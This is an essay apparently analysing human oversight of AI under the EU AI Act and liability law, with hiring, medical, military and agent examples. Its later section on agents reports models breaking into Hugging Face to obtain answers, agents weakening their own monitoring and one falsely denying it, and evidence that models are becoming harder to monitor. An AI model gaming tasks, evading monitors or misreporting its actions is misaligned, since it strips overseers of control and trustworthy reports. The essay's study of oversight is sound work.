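Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers form their own opinion before they see the AI's output, so that its score does not influence how they read the file. Research in which people had to think first partly supports this, although those people liked the software less. But the Danish recruiters saw the AI's list first, and the searches they did afterwards were the most balanced of all, so doing some independent work may matter more than doing it before seeing the AI's output.

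Another approach is to give people fewer and better-chosen cases, which the earlier error arithmetic also supports. One way to do this is conformal prediction, in which the software returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability, such as 95%. The software acts alone if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. Studies that Sterz and colleagues cite found that this made joint decisions more accurate on certain tasks. The method suits questions with a correct answer, such as which disease a scan shows, better than it suits hiring. It also means nobody checks the cases in which the software is confident but wrong.

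Practising on deliberate errors can help people get better at spotting them, but Green found the benefits of such training measures inconsistent. Some of the American participants took a test of unconscious racial associations, similar to those used in workplace bias training, before they read the CVs. They chose candidates who went against racial stereotypes up to 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence for such training.

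Feedback looks more promising. The European professionals asked for it, and the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. At Jobindex, the people recruiters contact can already say whether the job suited them. This feedback may be one reason the recruiters became more balanced over time, though the study was not designed to test that.

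Employers can also change the overseer's job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research on work design, argues that people are more likely to oversee AI well if they find the work meaningful and feel that they are mastering it. A recruiter who approves scores all day feels neither meaning nor mastery. The paper accepts that designers cannot stop a badly motivated person from doing the job badly.

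### Bias that no single reviewer can see

Even an attentive, well-meaning recruiter cannot spot some kinds of discrimination. Suppose a tool shortlists 30% of men and 20% of equally qualified women. A recruiter who handles ten applicants of each sex will see three men and two women on the list, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Someone who sees the results for 1,000 of each will find 300 men and 200 women, a gap that chance would almost never produce.

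*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, someone corrects or stops individual outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. In systemic oversight, someone studies results across many cases and has the system retrained or the work reorganised. In compliance oversight, someone enforces legal and contractual duties, as when a hospital officer uses patients' reports to order retraining.

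For the hiring tool, a recruiter would watch for obvious mistakes, such as a licence that the software overlooked. An analyst would compare shortlisting rates each month. A compliance officer would check that recruiters get the time specified in the instructions, and could suspend the tool if they don't. The EU Policy Lab reached a similar conclusion from the Joint Research Centre's experiment and called for a move from individual oversight to an integrated system that addresses both human and AI bias.

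Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three levels of ambition for oversight. The least demanding is handover, where a person takes control when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection requires the person to notice when an output is wrong. Synergy requires the person to correct wrong outputs and leave right ones alone, so that the two together do better than either alone. A law that requires only "effective" oversight leaves the level unspecified. The European professionals fell far short of synergy, since they overrode good advice as freely as bad.

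The framework, which came out of a research seminar, divides up the work of oversight but does not yet show that this division reduces harm. Systemic oversight usually comes too late to help the people whose outcomes it reviews, and it needs data that organisations may have good reasons not to collect. In 2021 Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender so that recruiters could not take it into account, and Kaya and Bogers had to infer it from first names for everyone who had not stated it.

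### Does a duty to oversee make bad systems respectable?

Green argues that people make poor overseers, and also that oversight policies give governments "a false sense of security" about adopting algorithms and let vendors and agencies avoid accountability for the harm these algorithms cause. An agency that could not defend a fully automated system might win acceptance for the same system by adding an official who signs off on its results. Gaube and colleagues share part of this worry, warning that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control.

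None of the experiments tests that argument directly. They measure whether people catch errors, while Green's claim is about how officials and the public behave when a law promises that people will catch them. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. This shows that companies often combine AI with human review in hiring, but not that they would have refused the AI without the review.

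One reply is that a weak check is better than none, because if a recruiter catches even a few wrongful rejections, those applicants benefit. For example, one person looked into Catherine Taylor's case and found the mistake that had made her lose her housing assistance.

Whether mandated review reduces total harm depends on how much harm it prevents and how much it encourages adoption. Suppose, using invented figures, that a tool does 100 units more harm at each agency than the process it replaces, and that human review prevents 20 of them. If ten agencies would use the tool without review, they would cause 1,000 units of additional harm. With review, the same ten would cause 800. But if the promise of oversight raises the number of agencies using the tool to 13, they would cause 1,040, which is more than if review had not been required.

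If review removes a share r of the harm, requiring it increases total harm once the requirement multiplies the number of users by more than 1/(1 − r). A check that removes 20% of the harm therefore increases the total if the number of users grows by more than 25%. A check that removes 80% would still reduce the total if the number of users grew almost fivefold. Green's argument is therefore strong against weak oversight but much less so against oversight that removes most of the harm.

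The reply also assumes that the check does some good. The professionals with the fair tool were free to override it, and this let them discriminate by nationality, which the tool ignored. Where reviewers do more harm than they prevent, a weak check is worse than none, even if nobody adopts a system because of it.

The value of an oversight duty also depends on what would happen without it. Green is writing about government agencies, which can decide not to use an algorithm. A private employer can usually buy a ranking tool whether or not the law requires oversight, so abolishing the duty would leave applicants with the same tool and no one able to overrule it. Green's warning is therefore more convincing for public bodies, which often need public acceptance before they automate, while the reply that some check is better than none is stronger for private companies.

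Green does not want to remove people from these decisions. In a co-written opinion article quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021), Green asks policymakers to engage with "the limits of human oversight" instead of treating human involvement as an antidote.

### Evidence before adoption

Green instead proposes "institutional oversight", which has two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm in the decision at all, and show that any human oversight it plans has empirical support. The public would then review those justifications democratically, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after approval. The impact assessment that the EU's AI Act will require from public bodies is much weaker, because they must describe their human oversight but need not show that it works.

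The Los Angeles study suggests that demanding evidence is realistic. The 66 students each received a free dinner and a $100 gift card, for a total of $6,600 in gift cards. Three research assistants labelled each of the 188 cases and spent an average of 14 minutes apiece, or about 130 hours in total. Building the software and training the participants cost more, but a court that handles up to 30,000 such requests a year could afford a trial on this scale. A small town that buys one tool for its housing office probably could not, and would need to share results with other towns.

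Agencies can share evidence about oversight only to a limited extent, because findings from one setting often do not hold in another. A vendor could cite the European experiment as evidence that people do not blindly follow AI, but a critic could cite the American one for the opposite conclusion. An agency would need to test oversight on its own kind of decision, with its own staff and normal workload, and repeat the test after major updates.

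Green's proposal could also protect bad practices that involve no software. The Los Angeles court was approving defective debt claims before anyone offered it a software assistant, and nobody had to prove that four minutes of human review was enough. If only new systems require evidence, debtors may be left with a worse process just because it is older. A fair test would also count the existing human process's errors.

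Private employers do not put their purchases to a vote, so the requirement for public approval is harder to extend to them than the demand for evidence. Before selling the hiring tool, a vendor could plant errors in its output and test whether recruiters catch them. An employer could compare shortlisting rates during a trial period in which the tool's scores had no effect. Neither test would require the recruiters to be good overseers, and if they approved every planted error, the employer would know that it could not rely on them.

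## Who answers when an overseen system does harm?

An employer may use a hiring tool even after a test shows that its recruiters miss most of the tool's mistakes. When a rejected applicant asks who is responsible, the vendor can blame the recruiter who approved the rejection, and the recruiter can say they relied on the tool's score.

### Machines that nobody fully controls

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines upset the usual way of assigning blame. We can fairly hold people responsible only if they had enough control, meaning they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives. With an ordinary product, the instructions determine who had control. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

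A machine that keeps learning after it is sold fits neither case. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns to save battery power by galloping, and then runs into a child. The parents did not choose the gallop, and the manufacturer did not program it and could not have predicted it. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap. He thought society would have to live with such gaps or give up the machines, and he considered giving them up unrealistic.

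The argument works better for blame than for compensation, although Matthias mostly treats the two together. A company that sells a robot designed to try out new movements can foresee that some will be dangerous, even if it can't say which. The law can also make an organisation pay without finding anyone who predicted the error. Constantino (2025), in *Accountable AI*, describes Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automatically compared welfare records with annual tax data and raised debts against people who could not disprove them. A court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government had to return the money. Robodebt's error came from a bad calculation rather than something the software had learned, but the government would have been the obvious party to answer in either case.

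Matthias considered human oversight in a footnote. He called it the "trivial solution" to have an expert verify each output and take responsibility for it, and rejected the idea because nobody would need the machine if an expert were available. His example was cancer-detection software for areas without a senior pathologist. His argument no longer holds in general, since employers with plenty of recruiters buy ranking tools to save time. But it does point to a problem with the EU's approach. If recruiters get enough time to check every application properly, the employer loses much of the saving, and so has a reason not to give them that time.

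### The human who takes the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes the opposite failure, in which a person takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank. That tank stayed full, which misled them into shutting off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish accepts that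 the operators' actions made things worse, but argues that the people who designed the control room and the managers who had ignored recurring problems with the filters also deserved blame.

Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg after alerting its operator too late. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but prosecutors never charged Uber. A person who did something wrong can still be a crumple zone if they carry an unfair share of the blame.

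A duty to appoint an overseer can close Matthias's responsibility gap or create Elish's moral crumple zone. A recruiter who has read the application, understands the score and is free to reverse a rejection has the kind of control Matthias requires, and can fairly answer for the decision. If the employer then triples the workload, the recruiter loses most of that control but is still named on each decision.

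*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a reviewer who handles 300 AI proposals a day, which leaves about a minute and a half for each in an eight-hour shift. It argues that the reviewer's approvals are evidence that the oversight design failed, and that the organisation remains responsible under data-protection law whatever the reviewer decides. It cautions that no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation behind an AI agent and the agent's human reviewer.

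*Don't blame me* points out that software which restricts an overseer's choices may prevent accidents but also weakens the link between that person's actions and the result. For example, a hiring tool that stops a recruiter from rejecting anyone who holds the required licence would probably prevent some mistakes. But if the restriction caused a bad decision, it would make little sense to blame the recruiter, and whoever chose the restriction should answer for it.

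### Two companies with duties, and few rights for the applicant

Constantino argues that oversight has to bind both the developer and the deployer of an AI system, because a deployer cannot control a system built without controls, and the controls are useless if the deployer assigns nobody capable of using them. Some lawyers read Article 14 of the AI Act as binding only developers, but Article 26 supports Constantino's view by giving deployers their own duties. In hiring, the vendor is therefore responsible for what the interface lets a recruiter do, and the employer for who uses it and how much time they have.

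Both companies answer mainly to public authorities, which can fine them. The Act gives the applicant a right to an explanation and lets anyone complain to an authority. But Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2026) note in *Europe Is Looking To Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them* that the authority need not investigate the complaint or even reply. The legislators assumed that other EU laws already gave people effective remedies. Those remedies depend on evidence, much of which is in the system's logs.

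### What a log has to contain

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article specifies minimum record contents only for remote biometric identification.

Article 12 requires the logs of a face-matching system to identify the people who verified a match, but it does not expressly require a hiring tool's logs to identify the recruiter. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes software for finding gaps in compliance, treats an operator ID as a mandatory field in logs generally, which goes further than the article's text. Real systems often lack one. A company in *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) kept logs that let its engineers trace exactly what its AI had done,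 but they identified only the customer organisation, not the individual user. Identifying users would have meant changing how people log in, and might have conflicted with their privacy.

Even a log that names a person may not show that oversight was possible. Janssen (2026) explains why in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*. Let E be the record and D the correct answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a person could intervene. The record is enough to answer the question only if some procedure f gives the correct answer, f(E) = D, in every case it is meant to cover.

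Suppose the logs of two employers contain the same line, "09:14:20, rejection approved, user 17". User 17 could have restored the applicant at one company but not at the other, where the administrator had switched off that function for junior staff. Even if the logs were tamper-proof, anyone judging from this entry alone whether user 17 could have restored the applicant would have to give the same answer for both companies, and would be wrong about one of them.

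Janssen concludes that the record must also show whether the person had authority to intervene at that moment and enough time to do so. For the hiring tool, that means logging the permissions on the recruiter's account, when the score appeared and when the rejection went out. These additions are necessary but not sufficient, since a record can have all the right fields and still be false. Janssen has designed an experiment with expert panels to test the claim but has not reported results. Besides the log, a court can consider the recruiter's testimony and the company's emails.

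*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* proposes recording more about the people involved, including changes of authority, the points at which oversight took place and who owned the final decision. These records might still omit a quota. A log that names the recruiter but omits the workload could make a crumple zone worse, because an investigator would find only the name of the person with the least control. The employer should therefore record how many cases it assigned per hour and which manager set that number. Such detailed logs can also be used to watch staff, so it would be sensible to limit their use to audits and complaints.

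### Suing the maker of defective software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 directive and makes manufacturers pay for certain damage from defective products even if nobody was careless. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the new directive treats software as a product however a company supplies it, including as a cloud service, and treats AI system providers as manufacturers. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

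Under these rules, the child injured by the robot dog could claim from the manufacturer without proving that anyone could have predicted the gallop. The manufacturer also could not avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale, if software within its control caused it. For compensating injuries like this one, the directive closes much of Matthias's gap.

One defence could reopen part of the responsibility gap. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Germany and at least eight other states let manufacturers avoid liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Finland's draft law omits this defence. A manufacturer might use it for behaviour that a machine learned by itself, but Matthias described that danger in 2004, so the manufacturer would have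 to explain why nobody could have discovered it.

The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Suppose an AI system proposes ten times the right dose of insulin, a doctor approves it and the patient is injured. Once the patient sues and presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence.

The court will presume that the system was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence. Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive* adds that the same presumption applies if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. It also applies if there is an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use. If the system was defective and the injury is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury. If technical complexity makes proof excessively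 difficult even after disclosure, the patient only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption with evidence of its own.

This could also make Article 14 useful in liability claims. Once the AI Act's duties apply, a patient could argue that a system without a working override breaks a mandatory safety requirement and that the court should therefore presume it defective. The doctor's approval should not protect the manufacturer from the patient's claim, because the directive does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to a victim when a third party contributed to the damage. The manufacturer could still try to recover some of the compensation from the hospital under national law.

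The directive helps a rejected job applicant much less. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss or corruption of data, but not unfair rejection or lost salary.

Another proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people bring claims under national law and let potential claimants obtain evidence before they sued. The Commission dropped it from its work programme on 11 February 2025 (Bauer, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, 2026) and formally withdrew it later that year, according to Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026). Under the Product Liability Directive, a court can order disclosure only after a case has begun. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier warn that people may therefore decide not to sue, or settle without seeing essential information.

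### Which countries are ready

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and most seem likely to be late. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken first steps and five with no known public progress. Germany published its act on 27 October, bringing the number that have finished to at least four of 27. Slovakia and the Netherlands were aiming to finish in the autumn. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

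The delay matters because private parties generally cannot bring claims against each other directly under a directive until the state has passed its own law. The national laws will also differ. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts will be able to order disclosure from suppliers, software companies and market surveillance authorities as well as from the defendant. These third parties may refuse to reveal their own trade secrets, and only the defendant's failure to disclose leads to a presumption of defect.

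The new rules cover only products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Britain may follow. Its Law Commission proposed in October that software and AI be treated as products, but the commission does not expect to publish its final report until late 2027.

### Twenty seconds and a quota

Suppose in March 2028, when the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, a woman in the EU applies for a warehouse job. The hiring tool fails to read her scanned forklift licence and marks her down for a two-year break to care for a child. It scores her 41 and recommends rejecting her. The recruiter has a quota of 180 applications an hour and approves the rejection after 20 seconds. Opening a scan and checking a licence takes 90 seconds, so he could do this for at most 40 of the 180.

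The applicant can ask the employer to explain the decision. If a court decided that a 20-second approval left the decision solely automated, she would have further rights under the GDPR. The recruiter has to explain himself to his employer, and a court could call him as a witness, but he owes the applicant no explanation under the AI Act. A market surveillance authority can demand the vendor's technical documentation, but the applicant can't.

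Her best claim is probably against the employer, for sex discrimination. If she can show facts that suggest discrimination, for instance that the tool penalises career breaks and that far more women than men take them, the employer must prove it did not discriminate. She could also seek compensation under the GDPR if the employer broke it.

A claim against the vendor would be harder, because she has no contract with it and the Product Liability Directive does not cover her loss. National law might still allow a claim based on fault. The employer could try to recover its losses from the vendor, unless their contract prevents this. The recruiter is seldom worth suing, but his employer may discipline him and call the rejection a human error.

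The outcome would depend on evidence that she mostly does not hold.

| Evidence | Who probably has it | What it could help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Times when the score appeared and the recruiter approved it | Employer or vendor | The review lasted 20 seconds |
| The quota and the manager who set it | Employer | The recruiter had no time to check the licence |
| Account permissions and earlier overrides | Employer or vendor | Whether he could restore applicants in practice |
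| Instructions for use | Both companies | Whether the employer ignored a minimum review time |
| Tests on scanned documents and career breaks | Vendor | Whether the vendor knew about the weaknesses |
| Shortlisting rates for women and men | Employer | Whether her case was part of a pattern |

On these facts, most of the responsibility belongs to the employer, which set a quota that made proper review impossible. The vendor would bear more of it if its tests had shown that the tool missed one in five scanned licences and the vendor had left this out of the instructions. The recruiter would deserve real blame if he had been given ten minutes for the review and had dismissed a warning that the tool could not read the licence.

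The employer must keep the logs for six months. If she first hears about the tool's problem with career breaks after that, the proof of the 20-second review may already be gone.

### The strike on a school in Minab

In war, the evidence can be even harder to get. The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

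Press reports that cite US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

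A human's approval of the strike would not by itself settle who was at fault. If the intelligence was outdated, the fault might lie with the people who maintained the target data, and if warnings were ignored, with whoever received them. If people relied too heavily on AI, the fault could lie with the officer who approved the target or with commanders who demanded too fast a pace. We can't tell how long anyone spent on the school from the average of one target every 86 seconds (a thousand in 24 hours), because many teams may have worked in parallel and some targets may have been prepared long before.

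To judge the officer fairly, an investigator would need to know how old the imagery on the screen was, and whether the officer received the warnings and had the time and authority to stop the strike. Without those facts, outsiders cannot tell whether the officer was careless or is about to take the blame for everyone else involved.

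## Can an oversight duty hold for AI agents and the most capable models?

The recruiter, the doctor and the officer each had one output to judge, whether a score, a dose or a target. An AI agent plans and takes many steps itself to reach a goal, using tools such as a web browser or an email account, and a person may never look at most of those steps.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) begins with an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and stocked drinks that employees wanted. It also sold metal cubes below cost, offered steep discounts when employees asked, and had lost money by the end of the month. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. A manager approving each sale might have found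 most of the discounts reasonable, because the loss came from their combined effect.

### More steps than a person can check

Suppose an employer replaces its ranking tool with a hiring agent and tells it to fill a warehouse job. The agent writes the advertisement, decides where to post it, searches for candidates, messages them, scores the replies, books interviews and sends rejections. Each task may take hundreds of small steps.

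*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for the head of a research group. If it handles 40 in an hour and she spends 90 seconds checking each one, checking takes the whole hour and she might as well answer them herself. Reading a monthly summary would take far less time, but the summary probably wouldn't show that the agent had told a journalist about unpublished results.

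Agents also run for longer without stopping. Anthropic found that the longest runs of Claude Code, its programming agent, grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes within three months. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test spent a weekend breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to a problem they were working on. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that in this and several similar cases that summer, people took at least several days, and sometimes months, to notice. A review that starts so late can help repair the damage but can't prevent it.

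Testing before release does not remove the problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that a persistent model has more chances to do something unwanted. When OpenAI's own staff used such a model, it failed in new ways that pre-release tests had missed, and the company paused access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside testers also get far less time with new models than before. Both facts create difficulties for product-safety law, which relies heavily on checks before the first sale.

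### What Article 14 takes for granted

Article 14's general duty of effective oversight could cover an agent as well as a ranking tool. But the article's fourth paragraph lists what overseers must be able to do, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this list assumes people can follow the system's behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible.

The power to "disregard, override or reverse the output" suits a tool that produces one score per applicant. But suppose the hiring agent searches only for people who have updated their profiles in the past three months. Parents on leave who have not done so never appear in its results, so the recruiter has no output about them to reverse. The duty to let overseers interpret the output correctly has the same weakness, because the harmful decision was an early step in a long search.

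Gardhouse and colleagues rightly identify two problems with the stop function. First, an automatic emergency shutdown works only if somebody has specified the triggering events in advance, which is hard to do for an agent in unfamiliar situations. A person can still press a stop button for a reason that nobody listed, but has to notice the reason first. Second, returning the system to an earlier state works only if a safe state exists. If the hiring agent has promised interviews to 12 people and told 200 others that the job is gone, stopping it does not take back the messages.

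They also find that the Act doesn't clearly oblige the deployer to carry out the oversight measures that the provider leaves to it, though a court could read the duty to follow the provider's instructions more broadly than they do. Whether the deployer has this obligation matters more for agents than for ranking tools, because the employer decides which accounts the agent can use and what it may do without approval. A provider that builds a hiring agent on another firm's model has to explain the agent's limitations, but the Act's disclosure rules may not give it enough detail about the model to do so.

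Many agents fall outside Article 14, which covers only high-risk systems. The hiring agent is high-risk because of its purpose, but an agent that answers a professor's email usually isn't, regardless of what it might do with her contacts.

### What people do when an agent asks permission

One way to keep a human in the loop is to make the agent ask for approval before each action. Claude Code did this by default, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the requests. That rate alone does not prove that users were careless, since most requests were probably harmless.

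Stronger evidence comes from a controlled study in which Anthropic paid for 1,053 professional testers to do coding work. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers, who did not know what the study was measuring, refused the command 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests.

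The automated check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused only six that the check had let through. Adding human review to the check would therefore have raised the share caught only slightly, from 89.0% to 89.6% (943 of the 1,053 commands).

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when customers let it run for longer. The testers also had no project of their own at risk, and a developer responsible for a real customer database might read more carefully. However, data from real use show the same pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

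Users also started a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks bypassed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that users give Claude Code more autonomy as they gain experience.

Even a good catch rate for single actions can be too low for a long task. Let p be the share of an agent's actions that are harmful, d the share of those that the check catches, and n the number of actions. If the actions are independent, the chance that at least one harmful action gets through is

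1 − [1 − p·(1 − d)]ⁿ.

The table uses the two catch rates from Anthropic's study and an invented rate of one harmful action in a thousand.

| Who checks | Chance of a miss in 200 actions | Chance of a miss in 2,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| A person who catches 13.6% | 16% | 82% |
| Software that catches 89% | 2% | 20% |

A regulator would therefore have to measure oversight of an agent over whole tasks to know whether it is effective. A test that plants errors in single outputs, like the tests proposed for ranking tools, would overstate how well the oversight works.

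### Setting limits before the agent acts

Claude Code's users behaved quite differently when the agent showed them a plan for the whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. Some of those rejections were surely matters of taste, but a rate that high means users were at least reading the plans. This suggests that human judgment is more useful before the work starts than during it.

In Baum and colleagues' theory of oversight, the person in charge writes a "normative agenda", which sets out the rules, constraints and values the agent must work within and the conditions under which it must stop and ask. The agent then acts on its own. Afterwards the person reads the logs and the agent's reasons, and revises the agenda for the next task.

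The professor might let her agent decline invitations from strangers, forbid it to mention unpublished results, and require it to ask her before answering any journalist. If she later finds that it sent a curt refusal to a student in trouble, she adds a rule about students.

Managers already delegate like this, setting goals beforehand and judging results afterwards. But a human assistant also picks up unwritten norms from colleagues and can ask what the boss cares about. Baum and colleagues think an agent can't be relied on to do this, so the person has to write down commitments that would normally go unsaid. Their example is a self-driving car that brakes and merges perfectly but hurries a passenger who wanted to get home safely rather than quickly. They may underestimate how much a current model can infer from a few lines of context, but that inference is hard to inspect, so there is still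 good reason to write the commitments down.

They would keep live intervention, with a person stepping in when the agent meets the conditions for stopping and asking. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, supports combining advance conditions with live intervention. It concludes that steering an agent beforehand, watching it work and auditing it afterwards are each necessary and each limited.

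### Is that "effective" oversight?

Article 14 requires oversight of AI systems "during the period in which they are in use". Baum and colleagues argue that limits written in advance can meet this requirement, because every task an agent performs has its own phases of instruction, action and inspection, all of which happen while the system is in use. Their argument applies to an employer who revises the limits between hiring rounds, but not to a vendor that fixes them once before the sale.

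Limits alone would still not satisfy the fourth paragraph, which also requires that overseers be able to intervene and stop the system. A hiring agent could plausibly comply if it worked within set limits, paused when it reached one, and had a stop control that froze unsent messages.

Whether such an arrangement prevents harm is a question of fact. Baum and colleagues name four points where it can fail: specification, translation, compliance and inspection. In hiring, the employer might forget to mention career breaks. The agent might interpret "recent experience preferred" as an instruction to reject everyone without it. It might interpret a limit correctly but still break it to fill the job. Or the employer might read only the agent's own summary and never discover the problem.

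Some of these failures are easier to prevent than others. If the agent's account has no permission to send rejections, the agent can't send them through that account, however it interprets its instructions. An instruction not to send them is a much weaker safeguard. Specifying the limits is the hardest part, because a limit covers only what somebody thought of. Automatic shutdowns have the same weakness.

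Anticipatory oversight probably counts as "effective" if software outside the agent enforces the limits on serious harms and those limits have been tested on tasks that encourage the agent to exceed them. Untested written instructions should not count, though a vendor could argue that the current wording of Article 14 allows them.

### Agents that weaken their own monitoring

Inspection depends on records that the agent has not changed. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened parts of an internal monitoring system during routine coding tasks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards but took ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them, and that one then wrongly denied having done so. In Baum and colleagues' terms, misreading the instructions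 looks like a failure of translation, and trusting the denial would have been a failure of inspection.

OpenAI did not rank these incidents among its most severe. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI thinks the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence but has no satisfying explanation yet. Whatever the cause, an employer should keep an agent's logs and alerts where the agent cannot edit them. Article 12 requires that high-risk systems be able to keep logs, but it does not expressly require protecting those logs from edits by the agent.

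Developers increasingly use one AI system to watch another because people can't keep up. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, call an agent monitorable to the extent that a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable. They found in pre-release tests at the UK's AI Security Institute that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

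This weakens the best reply to Anthropic's figures. An automated check that blocks 89% of dangerous commands from today's models may block a smaller share from next year's. A company that relies on such a check in place of human approval would need to repeat the test with each new model and be willing to keep the old model if the new one fails.

### What binds the developers of general-purpose models

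Most agents run on a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task and is built into other companies' products. The EU's AI Act has had separate rules for these models in force since August 2025. Developers must document their models and inform the companies that build on them. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act says pose "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026, while the high-risk rules for hiring tools do not apply yet.

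A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the code lists loss of control among the risks developers must address, and names the ability to evade human oversight as one source of it. But the code does not discuss any specific way to control agents, such as an emergency stop in the model itself. Oddly, from December 2027 a vendor must give its hiring tool a stop function, while the developer of the far more powerful model underneath must manage the risk of losing control but may choose any method it can defend. One reason to leave the method open is that nobody knows which controls will still work in two years.

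The main binding rules in the United States are state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight. New York's RAISE Act, due to apply from January 2027, also focuses on published safety plans and incident reports. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes both as transparency measures. California's framework binds a developer more than a voluntary promise would, because ignoring it can break the law, but the developer still writes it.

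The accord that six company heads signed with President Trump in September adds no legal duty, although Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

### What governments and companies have proposed

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The proposal is a principle for states to sign and does not yet include design requirements for developers.

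The same day, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published a more detailed outline for American legislation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) sets out its five rules:

- Companies would assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as of releasing them.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out mandatory tests.
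- Outside evaluators would have the kind of access that employees have.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future models.
- The government could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without matching safeguards.

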